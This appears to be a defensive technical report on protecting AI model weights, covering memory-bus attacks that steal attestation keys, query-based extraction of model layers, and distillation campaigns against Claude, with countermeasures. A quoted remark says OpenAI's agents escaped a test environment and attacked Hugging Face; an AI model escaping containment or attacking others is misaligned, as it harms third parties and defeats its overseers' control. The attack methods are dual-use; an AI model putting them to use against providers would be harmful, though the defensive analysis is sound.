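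The same researchers proposed TEESlice, which separates the public and private parts before training. A public model handles most of the computation on the ordinary chip, and the owner trains small private additions that run only in the protected area, so the exposed weights contain nothing private. In the researchers' tests, this was as secure as protecting the whole network, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier split designs. But TEESlice needs a suitable public model, so it offers little to a firm whose model is valuable because it was trained from scratch.

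Other later defences scramble the exposed weights instead of changing how the owner trains the model. As the previous section described, Zhou and colleagues broke three such schemes from 2025, again by comparing the scrambled weights with a public model. TEESlice avoids this attack because it exposes only weights that are already public. Like every other design in this section, it still depends on the protected area's contents staying secret.

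### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on the trusted execution environments in server processors. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. The data passing through it is encrypted, but an attacker can exploit a weakness in the encryption.

Server processors from Intel and AMD use deterministic memory encryption, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result. An observer who can't read the data can therefore still tell when a value repeats. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel stopped varying the encryption to increase the limit to a terabyte.

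| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel SGX and TDX; signing keys from an AMD protected virtual machine |

Battering RAM uses a board that interferes with memory addresses. Its designers say the board behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the checks (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). They then flip a switch, and the board redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of the researchers work, says an attacker needs only limited access to the motherboard and leaves no trace. The university suggests that maintenance staff could carry out the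 attack, so a data centre is not automatically safe either.

WireTap and TEE.fail observe memory traffic without altering it. To sign a report, the processor repeatedly reads entries from a table of precomputed values, and a few bits of the secret key determine which entry it reads each time. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the entries' encrypted forms. They matched memory traffic against it to identify each entry the processor read, which revealed the key a few bits at a time. They needed to observe only one signing operation.

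Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and second-hand parts, and recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyser. An earlier estimate of the cost of this kind of setup was about $170,000. They also needed control of the server's operating system to steer the relevant data to the one memory channel they could observe, but a server's owner already has that control.

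A stolen attestation key defeats the launch procedure. The attacker asks the key service for a challenge, writes a report containing the approved measurement and the attacker's own public key, and signs it with the stolen key. The signature is valid, the challenge is fresh and the chip isn't on a revocation list, so the service sends k to an ordinary computer with no protected memory. The stolen key can come from any genuine machine, not just the factory's server, unless the service accepts only particular chips.

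Requiring a report from the accelerator as well did not prevent this. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's check by presenting a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it came from their own. Meanwhile, they were running programs without any protection, including a front end for a language model.

None of the three demonstrations was designed to steal a model's weights. HyperTheft (2024), an attack listed by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, extracted weights by studying encrypted data in the same general way. An attacker with an attestation key wouldn't need to do this, because the key service would release the decryption key for the whole file.

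### When the attacker owns the machine

Intel and AMD reply that these products aren't designed to stop physical attacks, which fall outside their threat model. *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel's announcement about the third attack, says the research doesn't change this position. The announcement confirms that the attack affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6, whereas the two earlier attacks on SGX were specific to the third generation. SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue mitigations.

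The reply makes some sense for a cloud data centre, where guards and locked cages keep most people away from the motherboards and confidential computing deals with the remaining risk from hackers and remote administrators. Despite these attacks, a provider that rents servers from a large cloud company gains something from confidential computing.

The reply doesn't help the camera firm, because the car maker can open its own server whenever it likes. In a definition quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, says the technology should make it uneconomic for a machine's owner to get at protected data. An attack that took $170,000 and specialist skills might have been uneconomic for many models, but a $1,000 attack is worthwhile if replacing the model would take a competitor even a few weeks of engineers' time. On their own, current Intel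 and AMD server chips also can't meet RAND's condition of resistance to physical attack.

There is no sign of a fix for existing chips. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption with a microcode update, a software patch for the processor. Sakurai concludes that waiting for sturdier hardware is not realistic as of 2026.

Most fixes proposed since the attacks try to establish where a machine is. In Sakurai's design, TEE Anchor, an organisation that guards its servers well signs a certificate for the unique identity number of each processor it owns. The key service checks that the certified number matches the one in the attestation. An attacker who extracts a key from a machine at home can still sign reports, but the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the identity number of the attacker's own processor, which the organisation hasn't certified. The extra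 check took about five milliseconds.

Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors. AMD lets registered cloud companies use a signing key that identifies them. A group called Proof of Cloud keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, but its members must take costly steps such as inspecting machines in person. TEE Anchor covers more kinds of processor and costs less to run. However, Sakurai works for a confidential computing company and tested the Arm version only in an emulator.

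All these schemes assume that whoever houses the machine won't attack it. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach an endorsed machine. If the car maker endorses its own server, the certificate proves that the server belongs to the car maker, the party the firm is worried about.

The firm could still record the identity number of the processor in each server it installs and release keys only to those processors. A competitor who isn't a customer would then gain nothing by extracting a key from some other machine. The firm could also ask the car maker to put the server in a data centre run by a third party, or ship it in a sealed case with tamper sensors. Microsoft recommends physical controls for what measurement can't detect. These controls would make an attack slower and riskier for the car maker's staff, but a seal probably wouldn't stop a determined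 owner.

Some attacks on attestation don't require opening the case. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first to support SEV-SNP. AMD designed these chips so that breaking old firmware would not let anyone impersonate newer firmware, but an attacker with the root secret can forge a valid report for any firmware version, including fully patched ones.

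The attack needs full control of the server and the ability to replace its firmware. The server's owner already has both, though an outside hacker would find them hard to get. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack begins with a vulnerability it had already disclosed, but a key service still cannot distinguish the forged reports from real ones. The affected start-up code is built permanently into the chip, so the cautious policy is to refuse to release keys to Milan processors.

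### Weight Custody Manifest

Providers can automate this kind of release with Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a standard that the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026. It lets a model's owner specify the conditions under which a machine may decrypt the weights. "WCM protects the model from the customer," an OPAQUE executive said, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

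The release procedure is essentially the launch described above. The workload requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, and the processor and, where required, the accelerator produce attestation. The broker checks certificates, signatures, revocation and freshness before it encrypts the key for that workload. The owner can withdraw access later if the conditions change. A shared format for these steps would save a provider with many customers from having to write and check a separate release procedure for each type of hardware.

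The standard is still a developer preview. The 91 passing tests in its public test suite use made-up certificates in place of the manufacturers' real ones and skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator. The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in a single ordinary program with a placeholder key. The passing tests therefore show that the reference code follows its own rules, such as refusing to release a key when a value doesn't match, but not that a particular server protects anything.

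OPAQUE says it also ran the procedure on real hardware: an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence that the procedure works, although it comes from the company itself. The AMD and Intel tests also took place in the cloud, whereas the standard is largely meant for customers who run models on infrastructure they control.

The more serious limit, according to Help Net Security, is that a valid signature doesn't show whether the signing key is still inside the chip or an attacker has already extracted it. OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. For the camera firm, the standard would stop a car maker that copies the disk or logs in as administrator, but not one that buys an interposer.

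### Machines that lose contact

While a server is online, the key service can easily withdraw a key by refusing the server's next request or telling the protected program to erase its copy. If the car maker unplugs the network cable, neither method works, and a server that already has the key can keep running the model. Microsoft points out that disconnected machines can't rely on live revocation or security policy updates.

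Microsoft treats each key release as a lease. The program may use the key until a set time and must send fresh attestation to renew the lease. If the machine no longer matches the approved state, the key service doesn't renew the lease and the model stops. Microsoft can therefore end access by not renewing the lease, even when it can't reach the machine.

The length of the lease is a compromise between keeping the server running through outages and being able to cut it off quickly. If the server renews every r days and must survive an outage of D days, the lease has to last at least r + D days, since the connection may fail just before a renewal. A server that renews daily and must keep working through a four-day outage therefore needs a five-day lease. But if the firm decides to cut off the car maker just after a renewal, the server can keep running for another five days. A shorter lease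 would reduce that delay but raise the risk that a broken internet connection stops a production line.

The program also needs a clock that the server's owner can't change. On an ordinary machine, an administrator could keep setting the date back. The program could take the time from protected hardware, or it could instead count the parts it has inspected and stop at an agreed number. That count must be stored where the owner can't reset it by restoring an old copy of the disk.

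A lease works only if the software enforces its expiry date. Someone who has extracted k or copied the decrypted weights can ignore that date, and issuing a new key for the next lease doesn't stop them because the old key still decrypts the old file. Giving each customer a separate key limits the damage if a key is stolen before the customer has the matching file, but every customer's file contains the same weights.

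Cameras that never go online are the hardest case. The firm could send a technician with a laptop to collect each device's attestation, submit it to the key service and bring back the renewal. If every camera held the model, this would mean up to 10,000 renewals per lease period. Keeping the model on one server per factory instead would cut that number sharply. Without such visits, the firm would have to issue a lease that lasted the camera's whole working life, and could never withdraw the key.

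## What remote users can take from a hosted model

If the camera firm runs its model on its own servers, customers have no weight file to decrypt and no chip to probe. Their cameras still send images to the model and receive answers, and each answer reveals a little about how the model works. A user who collects enough answers can calculate the exact weights of a very small model. For large language models, published attacks have recovered only a small part of the weights. But a user can also train an imitation model on the answers, and American AI companies say competitors have done this on a huge scale.

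### Solving for a small model's weights

Imagine that the firm's first product used a much simpler model. It measured only the length x₁ and the depth x₂ of the worst scratch on a part, and combined them into a score:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights and b is a constant called the bias. The model converts the score into a probability that the part is defective, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and rejects the part if p is above 0.5. Statisticians call this logistic regression. If the service returns p exactly, a user can reverse the conversion with s = ln(p/(1 − p)), so each query gives a linear equation in three unknowns. Three queries are enough to solve for all of them, as long as the three inputs don't lie on a straight line. The easiest inputs to use are these:

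| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.119 | −2 | b = −2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 1 − b = 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | w₂ = −1 − b = 1 |

The parts supplier now knows that the model rejects a part when 3x₁ + x₂ is greater than 2, and can work out, without sending another query, which scratches will pass. A linear model with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so recovering the model takes d + 1 queries.

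In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed that this attack worked on commercial services. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which programs send requests to a service.) Copying a two-category model took 41 queries on average. Copying a model that recognised handwritten digits on Amazon's machine-learning service took 650 queries, 70 seconds and about seven cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts.

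The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on how many weights it has, not on how much data it was trained on. If a firm spent years photographing defects for its training data, that work would not make its model any harder to copy.

Tramèr and colleagues used a different method for decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of simple tests and have no equations to solve. BigML, another online service, returned confidence values so specific that most matched only one path through the tree. By changing one input at a time and watching for a new value, the researchers mapped a credit-scoring tree with 26 endpoints in 1,150 queries.

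They also used a copied model to recover the original's training data. With 41,216 queries, they copied a face-recognition model closely enough to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people it had learned to recognise. An earlier method, which queried the original model throughout, would have needed about 800,000 queries.

Neural networks are harder to copy because the attacker can't calculate the weights with a formula and has to search for values that fit the model's answers. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. At the same rate of five queries per parameter, copying the camera firm's 8-billion-parameter model would require 40 billion queries, which would take more than 1,200 years at one query per second.

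### One layer of a language model

Later researchers extracted somewhat deeper networks, but their methods don't work on commercial language models. Those models are far larger, return rounded outputs, and take words as input, so an attacker can't change the input slightly and measure the effect. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore targeted only the last layer.

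The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a weight matrix W to produce a score, called a logit, for each of the l tokens the model might produce next. h is much smaller than l. In the smallest of Meta's original LLaMA models, for example, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000. An attacker who collected that model's logits for thousands of prompts would therefore find that each set after the first 4,096 is a weighted sum of earlier ones, which reveals h. The attacker could also use the logits to recover W multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix G, but not W itself.

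Commercial services didn't return all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for only the five likeliest tokens, but it also let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Developers use this option to steer a model toward or away from certain words. The attackers used it to push four unlikely tokens at a time into the top five, next to the token R that the model already preferred. If y is a returned log-probability, z is the original logit and B is the added bias, then for each token i:

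zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Repeating this for the whole vocabulary, four tokens at a time, gives every logit relative to R.

Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the hidden dimension, h, of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full last layers of these versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not extract them. OpenAI gave permission for the tests, confirmed that the hidden dimensions were correct, and asked the researchers not to publish those for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

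Recovering the last layer is much less than stealing the whole model. In the smallest LLaMA, that layer holds about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover more of the model and no immediate practical use for the layer. The result matters to providers mainly because a user could extract weights by combining two options that looked harmless.

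OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Perhaps the simplest defence is to remove the bias option. This would stop the attack but also take a useful tool from developers, though a list of forbidden words could replace part of it. A provider could instead forbid requests that use both the bias option and log-probabilities. Developers would keep both options, and the attack would still be possible but cost about ten times as much.

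Later research has examined how much a service protects itself by returning only the top few probabilities. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) calculates what remains unknown when a service returns the top 5 or 20. If the returned values are true probabilities and add up to 0.97, for instance, the hidden tokens share only the remaining 0.03, so the limit hides little when the model is confident. The paper measures the copying of skills separately, because an imitation can pick up a skill without closely matching the original's probabilities.

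### Training a copy on the answers

Someone who wants the model's abilities doesn't need its weights. In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong model, saves the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. The new model has different weights and can have a different architecture. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

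Many recent language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that distillation works with final answers alone but considerably better with the reasoning included. Providers now often hide the reasoning or show only a summary.

A competitor could distil the camera firm's model without behaving unusually, by becoming a customer or paying one for access to a camera. A camera that inspects one part per second makes 86,400 queries a day, so the competitor would have a million labelled images in about 12 days. This would save it the cost of having experts label its photographs. The copy would probably be weakest on defects that seldom appear on a production line. The firm can estimate the danger by distilling its own model on 10,000, 100,000 and a million answers and measuring how good each copy is.

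### Campaigns against Claude and other models

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mostly sought Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

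Dividing 16 million exchanges by 24,000 accounts gives about 670 per account. Anthropic doesn't give the length of the campaigns, but over a month this would be 22 exchanges a day, which a developer could easily reach before lunch. Anthropic's later disclosures allow the same calculation for other campaigns:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | More than 25,000 | About 26 |
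| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |

The figures in the table's top row come from an accusation Anthropic made in June, which Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes. The other figures are from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. By then Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and it counted seven Chinese labs that had distilled Claude since February.

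In its September account, Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. Some of these requests contained passwords and confidential company documents. Anthropic doesn't say whether Moonshot saved all of these exchanges or only some, so the counts don't show exactly how much training data it obtained.

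OpenAI made similar complaints in a letter to a congressional committee dated 12 February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing efforts to "free-ride" on American models, and said that Chinese firms used outside routing services to get round its access restrictions.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI backed the US companies' claims in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six firms and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has publicly rejected such claims.

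The details call for some caution. Anthropic counted the exchanges and identified the culprits itself, from logs that outsiders can't inspect. It also has a commercial interest, and its February post argues for limits on chip exports to China. The agencies' advisory gets at least one date wrong. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The advisory also infers from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was central to the Chinese models, although a company can collect a lot of data without depending on it.

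Critics also object to the word "theft". Computer Weekly notes that many people have accused the same American firms of training on other people's work without permission. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post claim that the developer Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model. None of this contradicts the claim that someone ran thousands of fake accounts, and a provider can plan defences against such accounts without deciding who was right.

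### Controls at the gateway

A hosted model's gateway sees every request, so the provider can check users there before their queries reach the model.

Authentication lets the gateway refuse anyone without a valid account or key, with little inconvenience to honest users. It also lets the provider cut off one customer without affecting the rest. It does not stop the fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's reports, all of which had valid credentials.

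**Identity checks.** Anthropic can require users to prove who they are when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This makes each fake account more expensive, but resellers use false identities and stolen payment cards. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude, but the operator returned within days and later registered subscriptions under new identities. Honest users have to hand over personal documents and may lose access if they wrongly fail a check. Anthropic has also tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters often posed as them. The camera firm can verify its customers more easily because it sells equipment to factories it can visit, so an attacker would struggle to pose as 24,000 of them.

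**Regional restrictions.** Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Labs get around this by using resellers that send requests from other countries. Most of the accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The restriction adds a reseller's fee to the cost of an attack and gives the provider a reason to close accounts. It also denies the service to honest users in the excluded countries.

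**Rate limits.** A limit on each account caps an attacker's total at the limit multiplied by the number of accounts. With 24,000 accounts and a limit of 100 exchanges a day, an attacker could collect 16 million in a week. A limit that low would also interrupt programmers whose coding tools send hundreds of requests a day. It would still force some attackers to use more accounts. Alibaba would have needed 30,000 on its busiest day instead of about 3,500. But getting that many is feasible, because Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

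A provider can make a limit more effective by applying it to a group of accounts that seem to belong together. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. The agencies' advisory recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with traffic like a large company's. A legitimate customer with a big first job could look the same. Carlini and colleagues point out that linking accounts also creates a privacy risk, because it means pooling records of everyone's queries.

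**Less detailed outputs.** Returning only "pass" or "fail", without the probability, makes the equation-solving attack impossible, but other attacks still work. For their two-category linear models, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average without probabilities, 50 times as many as with them. One of the firm's cameras could send that many in 35 minutes. For some models with more categories, removing the probabilities increased the number of queries about a hundredfold.

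Rounding is an even weaker defense. If the service in the earlier example rounded its probabilities to two decimal places, the supplier would calculate weights of 2.99 and 1.00 instead of 3 and 1. Either change would also affect factory engineers, who may use the probabilities to decide which parts a person should recheck.

A chatbot has to give users an answer, but its provider can try to prevent copying by withholding the reasoning. *DistillGuard* (2026) compared several such defences and found that removing the reasoning worked best, but only for tasks that depend on reasoning. Providers can also rewrite the reasoning to make it less useful for training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that this lowered a copy's accuracy by up to 61.3%.

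More recent work suggests that such results may not last. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a defence could look effective immediately after distillation, then fail once the attacker trained the copy further with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. A provider should therefore test its defence against an attacker who keeps training the copy. An attacker can also expand summarised reasoning into a longer version, which can be useful for training even if it doesn't match the original.

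These measures also make the service worse for honest users. Summaries can introduce errors or leave out important steps, as *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes, which makes an answer harder to check. The US agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. If the provider suspects the wrong person, a paying customer gets worse answers without knowing it. For the camera firm, that could mean letting defective parts through, so it shouldn't use this measure at all.

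A single distillation query usually looks like any other. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) argues that the warning signs build up over many requests, so a provider should examine traffic over time. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary request for expert data analysis became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Monitoring let Anthropic detect MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign still collected over 13 million exchanges.

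Bans based on these logs can also have only a brief effect. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another group of accounts.

Logs need storage and protection, and many customers don't want a provider to keep their data. Some services promise to retain nothing, and the research platform that Anthropic banned used one of them to hide what its users were asking. The camera firm might compromise by keeping each result with a compact description of the image instead of the image. It could then notice if a camera suddenly started sending thousands of images of unrelated parts, without archiving pictures of its customers' products.

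None of these controls applies to answers that have already reached a legitimate user. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from apps and routing services that relay messages between users and the model. SenseTime did not need its own Claude account to get them. A provider can forbid its business customers from reselling answers, but it would have trouble detecting resale.

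### Stolen keys and suppliers' accounts

Programs usually identify themselves to a gateway with an API key, a long password sent with each request. Anyone with the key can use the account, and their requests look like the customer's to the gateway. Anthropic says resellers use stolen keys to give labs access to Claude. The real customer may then receive the bill or lose its account because of someone else's behaviour.

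Keys left in an app's code are easy to find. Anthropic describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched their code for passwords and keys. The camera firm would face the same problem if it put one key in the software of all 10,000 cameras. A thief who extracted the key from one camera could query the model from anywhere, and cancelling the key would shut down every customer's production line.

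Each camera should therefore have its own key, preferably in a security chip that can prove it holds the key without revealing it. The gateway can also reject a camera's requests unless they come from its factory's network address. A copied key would then be useless elsewhere, but the cameras would stop working if the factory changed internet provider without telling the firm. A customer could still misuse its own camera, but only at that camera's normal request rate.

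A provider also has to consider companies that hold keys or accounts for others. In several of the break-ins Anthropic investigated, attackers stole an organisation's AI keys from its software suppliers. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another attacker broke into one software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Strong passwords at those customers would not have helped if the software company could already read their data.

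The camera firm might hire a contractor to maintain cameras at several factories. The firm should give each technician a personal account that covers only the factories on that week's schedule and expires when the job ends. One shared account that works everywhere and shows the model's exact scores for troubleshooting would be more convenient, but anyone who stole its password could query the model as any customer and see more detail than any customer gets. With personal accounts, technicians would occasionally have to wait for access during an urgent repair, so the firm would need someone available to approve it, including at night if its customers' factories run around the clock.

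## Choosing between the cloud, a customer's site and the device

Someone can still build a good imitation of a model that a firm hosts, but the firm can watch for the attempt and close the accounts involved. It can do neither once it hands out the weights. That favours hosting, but some factories have no reliable connection, some customers won't let pictures leave the building, and servers cost money.

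Seven questions settle most cases. The first four can rule out a placement altogether, so they come before patching and cost.

| Question | How the answer affects the choice |
|---|---|
| 1. What harm or loss follows if the weights leak? | If it is serious, keep the weights off devices, and put them on a customer's site only with hardware-controlled keys |
| 2. Must the model work offline? | If so, at least part of the system has to run on the site or the device |
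| 3. How fast must it answer? | The cloud is out if its slowest usual answers miss the deadline on the real connection |
| 4. May the data leave the site? | If not, the model has to go to the data |
| 5. Must the provider be able to withdraw access? | It can do so at once in its own cloud, at the end of a lease on a customer's site, and never for published weights |
| 6. Who will patch it? | Whoever has the job must be able to reach every copy |
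| 7. What does it cost? | Compare the placements that remain |

If a leak of the model would ruin the firm but the customer needs to run it on an offline device, no placement suits both. The firm then has to supply a less valuable model or turn the customer down.

### The chance of one leak among 10,000 cameras

Suppose the firm puts its weights in every camera, and each camera has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching someone able to extract them. For n cameras, each with chance p, the chance that at least one reaches such a person is:

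1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So a risk that looks negligible for one camera becomes 63% for the fleet, and an attacker needs only one extraction to get the weights. The firm would have to cut each camera's chance of extraction to about one in a million to bring the fleet's risk down to 1%. It could also keep fewer copies of the weights. If the cameras are spread over 200 factories and only one server in each factory holds the weights, the original chance per machine gives a total risk of about 2%.

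The 1 in 10,000 is invented, and the risks to real cameras aren't independent. A competitor who wants the model will buy a camera on purpose, so the risk depends mostly on whether any competitor thinks the model is worth the effort. A low estimate of p therefore shouldn't reassure the firm much. In a list of security controls for model weights, RAND advises organisations to store weights on secure servers and not on local devices.

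### Connections and deadlines

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in guidance that took effect in July 2026, lists the usual reasons for running AI at the edge, including working through a lost connection, using less bandwidth and reducing latency, the delay between a request and its answer. Any gain in speed depends on the model, the hardware and the connection.

*Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception* (Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi, 2026) describes a test in which a humanoid robot sent questions about its camera images to an 11-billion-parameter model. Answers took an average of 1,600 milliseconds from a nearby server, about 5% less than the 1,685 from a cloud service. Generating the answer took more than 85% of the time on the nearby server, so a shorter network trip couldn't save much. The nearby copy also used compressed weights, so distance wasn't the only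 difference. A 2-billion-parameter model answered in under a second but got only 28% of the questions right on a robotics benchmark, against 41% for the larger model.

The camera firm's model returns a score instead of a sentence, so the network would account for a larger share of its delay. *INAR-VL* (2026) reports timings for a hosted model of the same size, 8 billion parameters at two bytes each. The server's graphics processor took 210 to 323 milliseconds, but the whole exchange took about 2,300 because the network and the tunnel carrying the traffic added about 2,000. Ahmad and colleagues' cloud service answered faster even though it had to write text, so not every connection adds two seconds.

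Over a slow connection, uploading an image can take longer than running the model on the device. In a test described in *Progressive Semantic Communication for Efficient Edge-Cloud Vision-Language Models* (2026), a small board sent an uncompressed image of 512 by 512 pixels to a server at one megabit per second. The upload took almost 8.8 seconds, or 94% of the total time, while the server computed the answer in about half a second. When the board ran the model itself, the computation took about 6.7 seconds, so the board was faster. But on those figures, the server would be faster on any connection above about 1.4 megabits per second. The board also sent the image as text, which made it a third larger. With an ordinary compressed photograph, the server would be faster at even lower connection speeds.

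Some comparisons change both the model and its location, so they are poor evidence about the effect of either. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) claims a tenfold reduction in latency, from 285 milliseconds in the cloud to 28 at the edge. But the cloud model has 675 billion parameters and the edge model has 14 billion, and the 285 milliseconds is a target, not a measurement. In *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025), a local model took 8.6 seconds to choose a landing spot, while hosted models took from 3.8 to 25.8 seconds.

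A server inside the factory can respond faster than a computer on the robot. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) compared a computer small enough to mount on a robot with larger graphics processors reached over Wi-Fi. The larger processors responded up to three times faster, including network time. With software that scheduled requests by deadline, one server with four graphics processors ran eight models for 64 robots and met at least 98% of its deadlines. Those models had 1 to 5 billion parameters, fewer than the camera firm's.

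The firm should also work out its deadline. Each answer must arrive before the part reaches the arm that removes rejects. That can take longer than a second even if the camera photographs one part per second, because several requests can be under way at once. On a belt moving at half a metre per second, a part travels 1.15 metres in 2.3 seconds, so moving the arm further down the belt might solve the problem. The slowest answers matter more than the average. If one answer in a thousand comes too late, a camera running 24 hours a day will let about 86 parts a day pass unchecked.

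### The case for keeping data and models local

A car maker that runs the model in its own building doesn't have to show its unreleased parts to anyone outside the company. Running locally also avoids gathering many customers' pictures in one place. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* argues that data that exists only on users' devices has no central point of attack. An attacker who breaks into one camera gets one factory's pictures, but one who breaks into a central store might get every customer's. Spreading the model over 10,000 machines therefore makes the weights easier to steal but the customers' data harder to steal in bulk.

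Running a model locally doesn't guarantee privacy, though. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that many devices come with cloud services turned on by default. It tells organisations to find hidden transfers to these services and to watch outbound traffic for unexpected destinations.

Customers may also want a model that nobody can take away. In Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j gives an example from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He says Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones. An open letter that Microsoft published in July argues more broadly that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. According to The Legal 500's *The Prevalence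 Of Open Models In AI* (2026), Canada's national AI strategy also presents open-source AI as an alternative to depending on a small number of proprietary systems.

A server in the customer's building keeps the customer's data private but doesn't necessarily make the customer independent of the provider. If the camera firm releases its key on a five-day lease, the car maker's pictures stay on site, but the firm can still stop the model by declining to renew the lease. The provider values being able to revoke access, but this puts the customer's production at risk, so the contract should specify when the firm may cut off service and how much notice it must give.

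### Private Cloud Compute

Apple built Private Cloud Compute so that iPhones could use large hosted models without Apple seeing users' requests. A messaging service can carry encrypted messages without being able to read them, but a hosted model needs the unencrypted prompt to produce an answer. In an ordinary cloud service, users can't verify the provider's promise not to keep logs, and an administrator repairing a server can often see the data on it.

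In Apple's solution, the user's phone checks a machine before sending it a request. This resembles the key release described earlier, in which the owner of the weights checks a machine before sending it a key.

Apple keeps a public log containing a fingerprint of every software version its servers may run, and it can't remove an entry unnoticed. When a phone has a request to send, Apple's load balancer (the service that shares work among servers) offers it a small group of servers. The phone checks each server's certificate, compares the server's attested software with the log, and encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address. A single-use credential shows that the request is valid without revealing who sent it.

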